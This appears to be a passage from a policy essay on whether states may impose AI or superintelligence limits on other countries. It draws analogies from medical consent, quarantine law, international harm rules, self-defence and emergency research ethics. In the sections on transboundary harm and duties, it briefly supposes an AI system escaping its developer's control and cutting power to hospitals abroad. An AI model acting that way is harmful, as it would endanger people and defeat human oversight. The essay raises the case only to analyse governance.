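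Northern's doctors and judges agreed that gangrene was the illness and amputation the treatment, but the coalition and a government persuaded by Bostrom would not agree on the problem or the remedy. If a patient turns down an operation because another qualified doctor has diagnosed a different illness, her refusal does not prove that she lacks the capacity to decide.

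## Does a refusal still count when it endangers others?

A patient who refuses an operation because she trusts a different doctor bears most of the consequences herself. If Catherine Shine had died after refusing the breathing tube, her family would have grieved, but nobody else would have been in danger. A government that builds superintelligence because it trusts its own risk estimate risks the lives of people in every other country. This is the largest difference between the medical cases and an imposed AI rule, and it suggests a justification that doesn't depend on what the unwilling state would have agreed to.

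### Quarantine and vaccination

Medicine already treats a refusal differently when it endangers others. In England, a woman with infectious tuberculosis may turn down the drugs that would cure her, but a magistrate can order her into isolation. The order protects the people she might infect, so it can be justified even if she is able to decide for herself. The magistrate does not have to claim that she would agree to it if she thought more clearly.

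The leading American case is about vaccination. In February 1902, with smallpox spreading in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the city's board of health ordered everyone who had not been successfully vaccinated since March 1897 to get vaccinated, and offered the vaccine free. A resident named Jacobson refused, because a vaccination had made him suffer badly as a child and he had seen a similar result in his son. A court fined him five dollars.

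In *Jacobson v. Massachusetts* (1905), the US Supreme Court upheld the fine, with two justices dissenting. Justice Harlan wrote that a community may protect itself against an epidemic "upon the principle of self-defense, of paramount necessity". He did not presume Jacobson's consent, which would have been absurd because Jacobson had taken his objection to the Supreme Court. Harlan gave the example of a traveller whose ship has had cases of yellow fever or cholera. Officials may sometimes quarantine him against his will, even if he seems healthy, until an inspection shows that the danger has passed.

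Jacobson had offered to prove that vaccination quite often caused serious injury and occasionally death. Harlan replied that the legislature must have known some doctors opposed vaccination, and that it had to choose between their view and the common one. Judges would overrule its choice only if the law had no real connection with public health or plainly violated constitutional rights. A coalition that wanted to act on a disputed danger would like the same freedom. But smallpox had already reached Cambridge, and most doctors had supported vaccination for nearly a century. AI researchers disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and which limits would prevent one.

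Harlan was also deferring to the legislature of Jacobson's own state. He stressed that Jacobson had chosen to stay in the city and enjoyed the protection of its government, and he described the state's power over public health as covering matters within its own territory. His reasoning supports making a resident comply with the rules of his own community, but it does not justify Cambridge vaccinating people in another country. A coalition shares no legislature with the state it wants to restrain, so it can invoke Harlan's principle of self-defence but has a much weaker claim to the deference he gave the legislature.

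The penalty was also mild, a five-dollar fine, and Jacobson's lawyer told the court that no American state vaccinated people by force. Such a fine is more like a tariff on a country's AI exports than an air strike on its data centres. Harlan also warned that judges could still step in if officials used their power oppressively, for example against someone whose health would make vaccination "cruel and inhuman in the last degree".

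### Whose consent is missing?

If a state builds superintelligence, people elsewhere can truthfully complain that it put them at risk without their consent. The state can make the same complaint if a coalition stops it, since it never accepted that restraint.

Many people have made the first complaint by signing the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported its launch on 22 October 2025. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) quotes the institute's co-founder Anthony Aguirre: "Nobody developing these AI systems has been asking humanity if this is OK." The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who also signed, wants the public to have a much stronger say.

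Aguirre adds that the institute did ask humanity, but the poll it published covered only the United States. In that poll, 64 percent said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5 percent supported unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, said 95 percent of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. If he was relying on the 5 percent figure, his claim doesn't follow, because someone can want regulation and still want their own country to develop it first.

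The statement calls for "strong public buy-in" but does not define it. If it means the support of most people in the world, the American and Chinese governments would need the approval of foreigners before they could build superintelligence. If it means everyone's support, a single country could block the technology forever.

The statement sets no such condition for the ban itself. A company can halt its own project without meeting one, just as a surgeon needs permission to operate but not to leave a patient alone. A coalition that halts somebody else's project is doing something to them, so it needs a separate justification. Its best justification is that a halt, unlike extinction, can end, although a war to enforce the halt would also do permanent harm.

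### Why driving is not wrong

Every driver puts pedestrians at slight risk without their consent. If imposing risk without consent were always wrong, driving to work would be wrong. A coalition that condemns an AI project because foreigners never agreed to the risk therefore has to explain how that risk differs from the risk of driving.

One difference is size. About 40,000 people a year die on American roads, or roughly one in 8,500. If AI had even a 0.1 percent chance of killing everyone each year, each person's risk from it would be more than eight times as high. But there is no obvious point at which a risk becomes too large, and small risks add up. If ten developers each ran a separate 1 percent risk of causing a catastrophe, the chance that at least one of them did so would be

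1 − 0.99^10,

or about 9.6 percent. Each developer could still say that its own contribution was small.

The simplest answer is to add up the costs and benefits for everybody. Driving probably passes this test, since people would lose a great deal without it. But this lets large gains for some people outweigh the deaths of others who gain nothing. For AI, the total also depends on the probabilities that governments dispute.

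The legal scholar George Fletcher, in *Fairness and Utility in Tort Theory* (1972), asks whether people expose one another to similar risks. Two pilots who fly near each other do, so neither can complain much about the other's flying. A woman in a house below endangers neither of them, so if a plane falls on her house, she has a strong claim to compensation even if the pilot was careful. On this view, the United States and China have weaker complaints about each other's AI than Barbados has about both, because Barbados does not expose them to comparable risk.

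In *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), the Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues that people have a right not to be put at risk by others, but that this right can be overridden when the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to their advantage. A pedestrian, for example, benefits from ambulances and deliveries, drivers need licences and usually insurance, and she can sue a driver who hits her. AI has far fewer such safeguards. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, found a clear gap between the people most vulnerable to AI's risks and those responsible for dealing with them. Aviation and medicine have a similar gap, but they address it with mandatory standards, enforcement and liability. The study describes such arrangements for AI as nascent or absent, which leaves vulnerable people with little recourse. A government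 that wanted to meet Hansson's test could start by creating these arrangements and sharing the benefits of its AI with the foreigners it puts at risk.

Another approach, which Johann Frick defends in *Contractualism and Social Risk* (2015), is to ask whether a policy is justifiable to each person given her own prospects at the time of the decision. A vaccine that will kill a few children may be justifiable if it improves every child's prospects at that time. A race to superintelligence is harder to justify to everyone because it might improve the prospects of a man with months to live, like Bostrom's heart patient, while worsening those of a healthy child.

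In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Robert Nozick argues that others may forbid an epileptic man to drive because he might have a seizure at the wheel, but that they must compensate him for the disadvantage because driving is such an important part of ordinary life. They would owe nothing to a man they stopped from playing Russian roulette on strangers. A government would compare its AI project to driving, while the coalition would compare it to Russian roulette. The coalition could still offer compensation, such as access to safe AI systems and the medicines they help to develop, whereas a developer that caused human extinction could not compensate anybody.

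These answers give different weight to different complaints, but none depends on what the unwilling state would have agreed to. A sufficiently reckless AI project would be unacceptable under all of them. Protecting others is therefore a better basis for an imposed rule than presumed consent, at least morally.

### Preventing harm across borders

The law on harm between countries draws heavily on a dispute over a Canadian smelter in Trail, British Columbia, whose fumes damaged crops and trees in Washington State. In 1941 arbitrators held that no country has the right to let fumes from its territory cause serious injury in another, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury.

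The International Law Commission cited that award in its separate 2001 articles on hazardous but lawful activities. The articles require a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to other countries, or at least to minimise the risk. The duty covers a low probability of disastrous harm, so a coalition would not need to show that a catastrophe was likely. A government also cannot escape the duty by underestimating the danger, because the commission judges risk by what a properly informed observer knew or should have known. This standard is stricter than the law on patients, who may disbelieve their doctors, but it is hard to apply to AI because well-informed observers give very different estimates of the risk.

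The harm must also come from the activity's "physical consequences". In the commission's example of a weapons stockpile, this includes the danger of an accidental explosion but not the danger that the owner will use the weapons in a war. By analogy, the articles might cover an AI system that escaped its developer's control and cut off power to hospitals abroad, but probably not a government's deliberate use of AI to dominate its rivals. Even the escaped system is a doubtful case, because the commission requires the activity itself to have a physical quality, and training an AI model is mostly computation.

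This duty requires only due diligence, so a state can meet it without preventing every accident. After chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government accepted responsibility for failing to regulate its pharmaceutical industry adequately. A government might similarly fail in its duty if it let companies train dangerous AI systems without any testing, but it might meet that duty by requiring serious testing and supervision, even if it allowed the project to continue.

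Under the commission's articles, countries that might be harmed have a right to help design ways of managing the risk, but no veto over the project. If the two sides cannot agree within six months on a peaceful way to settle a dispute, either can ask for an impartial fact-finding commission. The articles are not a treaty and give a coalition no right to halt the project, but they do give it good grounds to demand information, consultation and tests.

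### Countermeasures

When one state breaks an obligation to another, the injured state may respond by temporarily withholding something it owes the other. The commission calls this a countermeasure. The injured state might, for example, freeze the other's assets or suspend a trade agreement. A government that stops selling chips when no treaty obliges it to sell them does not need this justification.

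The main obstacle is that a countermeasure must respond to a breach that has already happened. No treaty forbids states from building superintelligence, and a state that stays out of a future treaty cannot break it, so the coalition would have to show that the state had breached some other obligation. The most promising candidate is the duty to regulate AI that *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* derives partly from the precautionary principle, which holds that scientific uncertainty is no reason to put off preventing irreversible harm.

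The article accepts that lawyers still debate what the principle requires. Even if a state has a duty to regulate AI, it could fulfil that duty with its own laws instead of adopting the coalition's rule. The coalition would therefore have to show that the state's laws were inadequate as well as different.

A state that takes countermeasures also does so at its own risk, because if it is mistaken about the breach, it may itself have broken the law. The emergency exception in medicine, by contrast, can protect a doctor who reasonably misreads the situation.

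Even a justified countermeasure must be proportionate and, as far as possible, reversible, and it must end once the other state complies. Except in urgent cases, the injured state must first give notice and offer to negotiate. Countermeasures may not involve the threat or use of force, so a coalition could perhaps freeze a state's assets but could not bomb a data centre.

It is also unclear which states could act. The commission listed cases in which governments put pressure on a state that had not injured them directly, such as the American ban on trade with Uganda in 1978, which cited genocide. But it thought such cases too few to establish a general right. While they could still prevent an AI catastrophe, the coalition's members might struggle to show that anyone had injured them.

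### Self-defence

Self-defence can justify force, which is why Scher and colleagues rely on it. But Article 51 of the United Nations Charter allows it in response to an armed attack, and the force used must be necessary and proportionate. A government that lets a company train an AI model, however recklessly, is not attacking another country in the ordinary sense. The case for self-defence would be much stronger if that government used AI to disable another country's power grid, or was about to. Many governments accept that a state may act just before an attack, but far fewer accept force against a danger that may be years away.

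The best-known precedent for acting early is Israel's bombing of the Osirak nuclear reactor in Iraq in June 1981. Israel claimed that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons, but the UN Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. Historians still disagree about whether it delayed Iraq's weapons programme or led Iraq to pursue it in secret. A data centre for training superintelligence would be a similar target, since its owner would deny any hostile purpose and the danger would lie in what might happen later. If a coalition bombed it, the project might also continue in secret and become harder to monitor.

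Morality may allow more than the law does. Nozick imagines an innocent man thrown down a well, who will crush you at the bottom unless you destroy him with a ray gun. Many people think you may defend yourself, although the man has done nothing wrong. If they are right, a coalition would not have to show that a government meant harm. But a data centre, unlike the falling man, may never hurt anyone, and an attack on it could kill the people who work there and start a war.

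### Carrying out someone else's duty

German private law covers both emergency rescue and the protection of others in its rules on people who look after someone else's affairs without instructions. Under the German Civil Code, in the Federal Ministry of Justice's English translation, the helper must act in the other person's interests, with regard to her real or presumed wishes. If he should have realised that she would object, he is liable for any resulting damage.

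Under the exception in section 679, a person's objection to being helped does not count if, without the helper, she would fail to carry out in time a duty whose fulfilment is in the public interest. Suppose a woman's garden wall is about to fall onto a busy street, and she refuses to secure it although the law requires her to. A neighbour who props it up could rely on the section without claiming that she would have agreed. Some wrongful refusals are also void under Estlund's theory, but it gives nobody permission to act in the refuser's place, whereas section 679 gives some protection to a person who does.

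A coalition that used this rule as a model would first have to identify the unwilling state's duty. Suppose an AI system has escaped a company's control, and the company's government has a duty to contain it but does nothing. Outsiders who contained the system would be much like the neighbour. If they went on to dismantle the country's AI industry, they would be doing far more than the government had a duty to do.

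The helper must also notify the other person as soon as appropriate and wait for her decision, unless delay would be dangerous. He can then claim his expenses, even though she objected. According to *Management of Another's Affairs without a Mandate (Negotiorum Gestio)* in the Max Planck Encyclopedia of European Private Law, most cases in this area of law are about who pays, for instance when a public authority wants a reward for putting out a fire. Section 679 is a rule of German private law and does not govern relations between states. It would be more useful as a model for a treaty clause in which governments agree in advance to let others contain an escaped system if they fail to do it themselves.

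### States that build AI and states that do not

All of these grounds depend on a danger that the restrained state creates for others. They therefore apply very differently to different countries.

| What the country does | Danger to other countries | What protecting them might justify |
|---|---|---|
| Trains the most advanced AI models | Direct, though experts dispute its size | Limits on training, and inspections to check them |
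| Hosts large data centres for foreign developers | Depends on what the developers do there | Limits on dangerous uses of those data centres |
| Uses models that others have built | Mainly misuse, such as cyberattacks | Action against the misuse |
| Has little computing power and no advanced AI projects | Almost none for now | Very little |

A coalition could cite the Cambridge order in support of wider rules, because it covered healthy people as well as sick ones. Anyone without protection could catch smallpox and pass it on, and the coalition could argue that any country might likewise host a dangerous project if developers moved there to escape limits elsewhere. This is a real possibility for a country with cheap electricity and plenty of chips, but much less plausible for one whose grid could not support a large data centre. The ruling was also limited, since Harlan upheld a requirement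 that applied while smallpox was already in the city, and he left room for judges to protect people when officials went beyond what public safety required.

Protecting others might still justify a light measure, such as a duty to report large purchases of AI chips, for countries that could soon host such projects. It would not justify denying a country ordinary AI tools for its hospitals and schools, which endanger nobody abroad. If the coalition wanted to restrict those tools for the country's own good, it would again be relying on presumed consent, when it could simply ask the government.

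On Fletcher's view, countries without advanced AI have the strongest complaint against those that build it, because they bear the risk and impose almost none in return. They can make the same complaint against the coalition's own members. If the United States helped impose a limit on a smaller rival to protect the world, it would have to accept at least as strict a limit on its own companies, whose projects endanger the same people.

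## Who could act as the doctor, and under what safeguards?

The emergency exception gives a doctor great power over someone who cannot object, and most people accept this partly because of the doctor's position. She has years of training and has seen many bleeding patients recover after a transfusion. She also has a duty to the patient. *Waiver of Consent in Medical Procedure Research* (Stonecipher, 2007) treats this duty as one source of the exception. She may earn a fee, but she gains nothing if the patient ends up weaker. If she treats him without meeting the exception's conditions, he can sue her for battery.

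A state that restricts other countries' AI while building advanced AI itself is in a very different position. Its officials may understand the technology well, but nobody has any experience of preventing an AI catastrophe. They owe their first duty to their own citizens, and their country benefits if a rival falls behind. The intervention may be necessary, but the rival would be right to want a second opinion. Darlene Allen's estate had a similar suspicion about motives when it alleged that the hospital staff were really helping the police.

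A powerful state is also hard to hold liable. In 1986 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States had broken international law by supporting rebels in Nicaragua and mining its harbours. The American government rejected the ruling and never paid compensation. If a coalition wrongly destroyed a small state's data centre, that state could expect similar difficulty getting compensation.

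A country with no AI industry, such as Barbados, would have less to gain from a limit, but it lacks the power to enforce one. It could still help decide whether there is an emergency, even if other states had to act on the decision.

The obvious legal candidate is the UN Security Council, because UN members promise in Article 25 of the Charter to carry out its decisions. A limit imposed by the council would rest on the actual consent each state gave when it joined, not on presumed consent. The council could act as the doctor for almost every country, but the United States and China, whose AI projects matter most, are permanent members, and either could veto a limit on itself.

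### When any of several states could act

Suppose ten states could each disable a foreign AI project that they suspect of being about to cause a catastrophe. The project is in fact harmless, but each state has a 5 percent chance of wrongly deciding to act. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them acts is

1 − 0.95^10,

or about 40 percent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises even if every state wants only what is best for the world and none is biased, because the most alarmed state decides for all of them. A hospital would have the same problem if any doctor in the building could walk in and operate, and it avoids this by putting one team in charge of each patient.

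The coalition could also cite the unilateralist's curse. If several companies could each launch superintelligence, the most optimistic one would decide for everybody, which is a good reason for a common limit. Bostrom and colleagues give a similar example in which twenty nations can cool the planet, nineteen decide against it, and the twentieth goes ahead.

They also describe the reverse problem, in which any one actor can block something worthwhile, such as a treaty that every signatory must ratify. The number of states that must agree before anyone acts therefore matters a great deal. The table assumes ten states, each with a 5 percent chance of misjudging the project, whether the project is harmless or dangerous.

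| States that must agree | Chance of acting against a harmless project | Chance of failing to act against a dangerous one |
|---|---|---|
| One | 40 percent | Almost zero |
| Two | 9 percent | Almost zero |
| Six | Almost zero | Less than 0.01 percent |
| All ten | Almost zero | 40 percent |

Even one second opinion reduces the chance of a mistaken attack from 40 percent to 9 percent, and a majority vote nearly eliminates both kinds of error. But these figures are too optimistic, because governments' mistakes are not independent. If all ten relied on the same American intelligence report, they could all be wrong, as several governments were about Iraq's weapons in 2003. A vote is much more reliable if the governments have evidence of their own.

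Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies. States could share their evidence before acting. They could also require stronger evidence when others have considered the same question and held back. In one version of their model, an actor on its own should go ahead whenever its estimate of the benefit is above zero. If three others could also act, it should go ahead only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. Finally, states could defer to an existing institution or a majority vote, even when they disagree with the result.

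It is not obvious who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act leaves out anyone who never acquired the means because they thought the idea was bad. It may also leave out millions of people who would bear the consequences. If only states able to destroy a foreign data centre could vote on destroying one, most of the world would have no say.

Deferring to the majority can be a mistake, because lone dissenters are sometimes right. Bostrom and colleagues discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them would presumably have opposed it. A state that saw an AI catastrophe coming before anyone else might be in Ellsberg's position. But it could publish its evidence, as he did, which would be far less dangerous than attacking by itself.

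### Experiments on patients who cannot consent

Nobody has ever prevented an AI catastrophe, so a coalition would be more like a researcher testing a new treatment than a doctor giving a routine transfusion. American law lets researchers test treatments in emergencies without asking the patients first. Any resident of the community where such a trial takes place could become a subject, because nobody knows who will be in a car crash next month.

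The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) created the rule in 1996, calling it a "narrow exception" to the requirement of consent in *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996). *Public Approval of Exception From Informed Consent in Emergency Clinical Trials* (Feldman, Hey and colleagues, 2019) reports that researchers had enrolled more than 45,000 patients under the rule by 2018.

The rule is section 50.24 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, and eCFR's *Exception from informed consent requirements for emergency research* gives its text. The patients must be in a life-threatening situation for which existing treatments are unproven or unsatisfactory. They must be unable to consent, with no time to reach anyone who could consent for them. The treatment must also offer them a direct benefit, so it isn't enough that future patients would gain. Researchers then have to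 meet further requirements:

- A review board, which is a committee that vets research on people, must approve the trial. A doctor who is not taking part in the trial must agree.
- Researchers must consult representatives of the communities from which the patients will come.
- They must announce the plans, risks and expected benefits before the trial, and publish the results afterwards.
- An independent committee must monitor the data while the trial is running.
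- Researchers must define in advance how long they have to give the treatment. During that time they must try to reach someone who can consent, or failing that a relative who can object.
- Someone must tell the patient or family about the trial at the earliest feasible opportunity, and that the patient may leave it at any time without penalty.

The rule gives people no general right to opt out beforehand, but some trials do. For instance, residents can ask for a bracelet so that ambulance crews know not to enrol them. A coalition that copied this practice would have to exempt any state that had announced its refusal in advance, including the United States if it kept its present position.

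Another provision helps against the unilateralist's curse. If a review board rejects a trial, it must give its reasons in writing, and the sponsor must pass them on to the FDA and to other boards considering the same trial or a similar one. Otherwise a company could keep applying to boards until one approved the trial. A coalition could adopt the same practice, so that a state whose request for action was refused would have to disclose the refusal if it took the request to a friendlier body.

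### The PolyHeme trial

The best-known dispute about the rule concerns PolyHeme, a blood substitute made by Northfield Laboratories. Ambulances usually stock saline (salt water), which replaces lost fluid but does not carry oxygen. PolyHeme does carry oxygen, and medics can give it without checking the patient's blood type. In the trial, badly bleeding patients received either PolyHeme or saline in the ambulance. In hospital, the saline group got blood, while the others stayed on PolyHeme for up to 12 hours or six units.

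Senator Grassley (2006), who chaired the Finance Committee, asked the FDA to respond to an open letter by Kenneth Kipnis, Nancy King and Robert Nelson about the trial. The three supported the ambulance stage, since medics had nothing better to offer, but argued that the waiver of consent should end as soon as suitable blood was available. Hospitals had a standard treatment, and the trial withheld it from patients who had never agreed to go without it.

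The typical journey to hospital took only 26 minutes, so patients could spend far longer on PolyHeme in the hospital, where blood was available, than in the ambulance. Kipnis, King and Nelson suspected that the 12 hours were meant to imitate a battlefield, where evacuation can take that long. If so, injured civilians were taking a risk for the benefit of soldiers. A coalition would invite the same complaint if it told a state that a limit was for that state's protection but had designed the limit for its own members' security.

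Much of the argument was about the word "unsatisfactory". Under FDA guidance from 1998, a treatment could count as unproven or unsatisfactory if doctors did not know whether the new one was better. Stonecipher objects that blood works in about 75 percent of cases, and that the condition excludes almost nothing if any treatment with room for improvement is unsatisfactory. Every country's AI law also has room for improvement, so if the coalition could treat an imperfect law as no protection, it could override any state's own rules.

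Several review boards had noticed the problem and refused to approve the trial, but boards in 18 states approved it. The rule requires sponsors to share such refusals. Kipnis, King and Nelson could not confirm that anyone had formally reported the problem to the FDA or alerted the other boards, so this safeguard may not have worked.

The trial enrolled 714 patients. Within 30 days, 13.4 percent of those assigned to PolyHeme had died, compared with 9.6 percent of the others. The difference could have been due to chance, and the investigators concluded that PolyHeme could still be worthwhile where blood is unavailable. The FDA declined to approve it in 2009.

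### What the patients thought afterwards

Most patients in such trials are not angry about having been enrolled. *Patient and Surrogate Postenrollment Perspectives on Research* (2020) surveyed 317 patients and surrogates from a trial of drugs for prolonged seizures. Only 10 percent disagreed with the statement that they were glad to have been included. But 27 percent disagreed with enrolment without prior consent. The share was 36 percent among Black participants and 23 percent among white participants.

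The gap between 10 and 27 percent fits Enoch's distinction between non-alienation and the final say. Some patients had no complaint about the treatment but still thought somebody should have asked them. Governments would probably care about being asked even more than patients do.

Approval also depends on how the trial turns out. Campwala, Guyette and colleagues (2020), in *Patient and surrogate attitudes via an interviewer-administered survey*, interviewed 93 patients and surrogates from a trial that gave plasma, the liquid part of blood, to injured people in air ambulances. At first, 88 percent agreed with having been enrolled without consent. This rose to 95 percent when they were told that plasma had reduced deaths, and fell to 80 percent when they were asked to imagine that it had made no difference or done harm. An AI rule would probably never produce a result as clear as the plasma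 trial's, so a coalition should expect less approval.

These surveys have serious gaps. In *Attitudes of patients and family members towards deferred and waived consent* (Eussen, van de Koolwijk and colleagues, 2026), 26 of 32 respondents approved of how a Dutch cardiac arrest trial had handled consent. But 57 patients had died before anyone could consent, and the researchers managed to approach only eight of their relatives, so the survey may have missed the families with most reason to object.

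Asking for consent afterwards can also pressure people to agree. *Perspectives of ICU Patients on Deferred Consent* found that 61 percent of patients were content that an intensive care study had started without their consent, but two patients said they felt forced to agree because the study was already under way. A government would feel far more pressure if the coalition asked for its consent after sending in inspectors or disabling a data centre.

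Consultation before a trial often reaches very few of the people it is meant for. None of the people Campwala and colleagues interviewed had heard of the plasma trial through the consultation or known they could opt out, and about 9 percent said they would have opted out. A telephone study of more than 10,000 residents around Albany, New York, found that essentially nobody knew about the PolyHeme trial, according to Bioethics Today's *The Wonders of Polyheme...By Press Release*. Its author belonged to the group that ran the study.

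Feldman and colleagues collected surveys of 42,448 people from 27 trials. Of those surveyed, 73 percent would have accepted being enrolled themselves, but only 58 percent approved in principle of skipping consent. Black people made up about 29 percent of the patients in such trials whose race was known, but only 16 percent of those surveyed. Groups with more Black respondents also approved less. The researchers had consulted too few of the people most likely to end up in the trials, who were also the most doubtful. A coalition could easily repeat this mistake by consulting its allies and treating their support as the whole world's.

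### Research ethics for a whole planet

Ethicists have already asked how everyone on Earth could consent to climate engineering. The most discussed method is spraying particles into the upper atmosphere to reflect some sunlight and cool the planet. A large experiment could change rainfall in countries that never agreed to it.

David Morrow, Robert Kopp and Michael Oppenheimer adapted medical research ethics to this problem in *Toward Ethical Norms and Institutions for Climate Engineering Research* (2009). They proposed three principles:

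- Scientists should secure the consent of the global public, expressed through governments, before they begin empirical research.
- They should seek a favourable balance of risks and benefits, share both fairly and protect people's basic rights.
- They should make each experiment no longer, larger or more intense than they need to test their hypothesis.

Morrow helped present such ideas the following year at a conference in Asilomar, California. Slate's *Should geoengineering tests be governed by the principles of medical ethics?* (2010) reports that the ethicists there started from the Belmont Report, a 1979 statement of American research ethics whose first principle requires researchers to seek informed consent. American microbiologists had halted some of their own genetic experiments in 1974 until they could agree on safety guidelines, which they did at Asilomar the next year. A coalition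 that kept building AI could not claim, as they could, to have restrained itself before asking anything of others.

Morrow, Kopp and Oppenheimer's work is the closest precedent for applying medical ethics to the whole world, and it does not support presuming consent. Because researchers could not ask every individual, the three proposed that governments consent on people's behalf, not that consent be waived as in an emergency.

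One difficulty with their approach is that a government might not represent its people. Another is that if every government must agree, a single refusal can block a useful experiment. C2G's *Can solar geoengineering be democratically governed?* argues that no political process for making binding decisions can include a right to opt out. Citizens who lose a vote cannot opt out of the result, but they were able to vote. The argument therefore supports a coalition only if the states it wants to bind took part in the decision.

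Thompson (2026), in *Engineering our Planet*, draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the fact that no community can opt out of the effects. He thinks communities therefore need a say in what scientists study, how they do it and who controls the research. He also warns that research without legitimacy provokes backlash and bans. Harvard researchers met such backlash in 2021, when the Saami Council, which represents Indigenous people in northern Europe, objected to their planned balloon flight in Sweden. The flight was only meant to test equipment and would have released no particles, but it never took place.

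Another objection is that a small experiment may reveal little about cooling the planet. Scientists might have to spray particles on a large scale for years to learn the effects, and by then the experiment would be hard to distinguish from full deployment. Testing limits on AI raises a similar problem, since a short freeze on one project could show whether a government would cooperate but not whether a permanent limit would prevent a catastrophe.

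A coalition could fairly say that building superintelligence is itself an experiment on all of humanity, but enforcing a halt would be one too.

### Safeguards for an imposed AI rule

If a coalition took medicine seriously as its model, it would have to accept at least five safeguards.

1. *An independent body confirms the emergency.* Its members should have no stake in the coalition's AI companies, and some should come from countries outside the coalition. They should see the evidence themselves and publish their reasons as far as they safely can. Climate researchers have begun to accept this kind of scrutiny. Legal Planet's *An Ethical Framework for Climate Intervention Research* (2024) describes a framework under which an independent body must approve risky projects before they start, with closer checks on larger ones.
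2. *The measure is the least that will do.* If pausing one training run would be enough, the coalition should not disable the whole data centre.
3. *It expires.* Emergency researchers must define their window for treatment in advance, and the coalition should fix an end date in the same way. To continue past that date, it would need the independent body to confirm the emergency again.
4. *It can be reversed.* The coalition can restore a data centre's power supply, but it cannot bring back a model after destroying every copy. It should instead have someone neutral keep a sealed copy, if that is safe.
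5. *Those bound are asked as soon as possible.* The coalition should contact the government before acting if it can, and otherwise keep trying until somebody answers.

The fifth safeguard, which lets a patient who wakes up during a trial leave it without penalty, is the hardest for a coalition to accept. If states had the same right, a government determined to build superintelligence would leave, and the rule would fail. The coalition could refuse to let it leave, but would then have to justify holding it to the rule by the danger to other countries instead of by presumed consent.

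Because no court could hold the coalition liable, it should also accept some other form of liability. Its members could pay into a fund before they act and let independent arbitrators award the money to the state if there turns out to have been no emergency. If the members were unwilling to risk their money, others would not have much confidence in their evidence.

### How existing proposals compare

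No proposal so far is presented as emergency medicine, so failing this test does not refute any of them. The test shows only whether presumed consent could justify a proposal if its own grounds, such as self-defence, were not enough.

| Safeguard | American chip export controls | *Superintelligence Strategy* | Moratorium draft by Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent confirmation | No; the American government decides | No; each rival judges for itself | Partly; the treaty's own bodies check, but a member may act first |
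| Least that will do | Partly; they target powerful chips | Partly; sabotage can start small | Yes on paper; force is a last resort |
| Expiry | No fixed date | No fixed date | Each intervention ends with the danger, but the moratorium has no fixed date |
| Reversibility | Good | Poor once strikes begin | Poor if members destroy hardware |
| Asking those bound | Not required | Warnings and talks, but no need for consent | Invites every state to join |

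*Chip export controls* are the mildest of the three because they mostly withhold a country's own products. But the American controls also cover some chips that foreign companies make abroad with American technology, and for those companies and their customers, the controls are much more like an imposed rule.

The controls are fairly easy to reverse, and the American government has revised them repeatedly since 2022. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to consider sales to China of chips about as powerful as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them. Among other conditions, sellers must certify that American customers will not face shortages. President Trump had announced a month earlier that the government would take 25 percent of the proceeds. The department has generally justified the controls by national security, especially China's military use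 of AI. But if selling a chip to China is dangerous, giving the American government a share of the price does not make it safer. It would be very odd to run an emergency treatment this way, though the approach makes sense as trade and security policy.

*Superintelligence Strategy* does worst. Hendrycks and colleagues rely on threats of sabotage, so each rival has to judge for itself when a project has gone too far. These are the conditions in which the unilateralist's curse arises. Fear of retaliation might make states more cautious than the 5 percent in the example suggests, but self-interest could make them less cautious, since they would be attacking a competitor. The strategy includes sensible precautions, such as making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities. But it also encourages states to compete in AI, so a state could sabotage a rival's project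 and go straight back to its own.

*The moratorium draft* comes closest. Under it, the United States and China would lead the coalition and stop their own dangerous projects, which would remove much of the conflict of interest. A member that uses force against a state outside the treaty would have to publicly explain its purpose and the conditions for stopping, and the coalition's governing council would review the action. These safeguards are more than most states have offered before a military strike.

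The largest gap is that nobody outside the membership has to confirm the emergency. A member may act on evidence it considers credible, and the council that reviews the action afterward consists of other members. It is as if a surgeon operated and then asked her partners in the practice whether the operation had been necessary. The moratorium is also meant to last until people can build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

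The drafters could close much of this gap without giving up the treaty. They could let members act before confirmation only against an incident already in progress, and only for a few days. For slower dangers, a panel that included people from non-member states would have to examine the evidence and hear from the government concerned before members could act.
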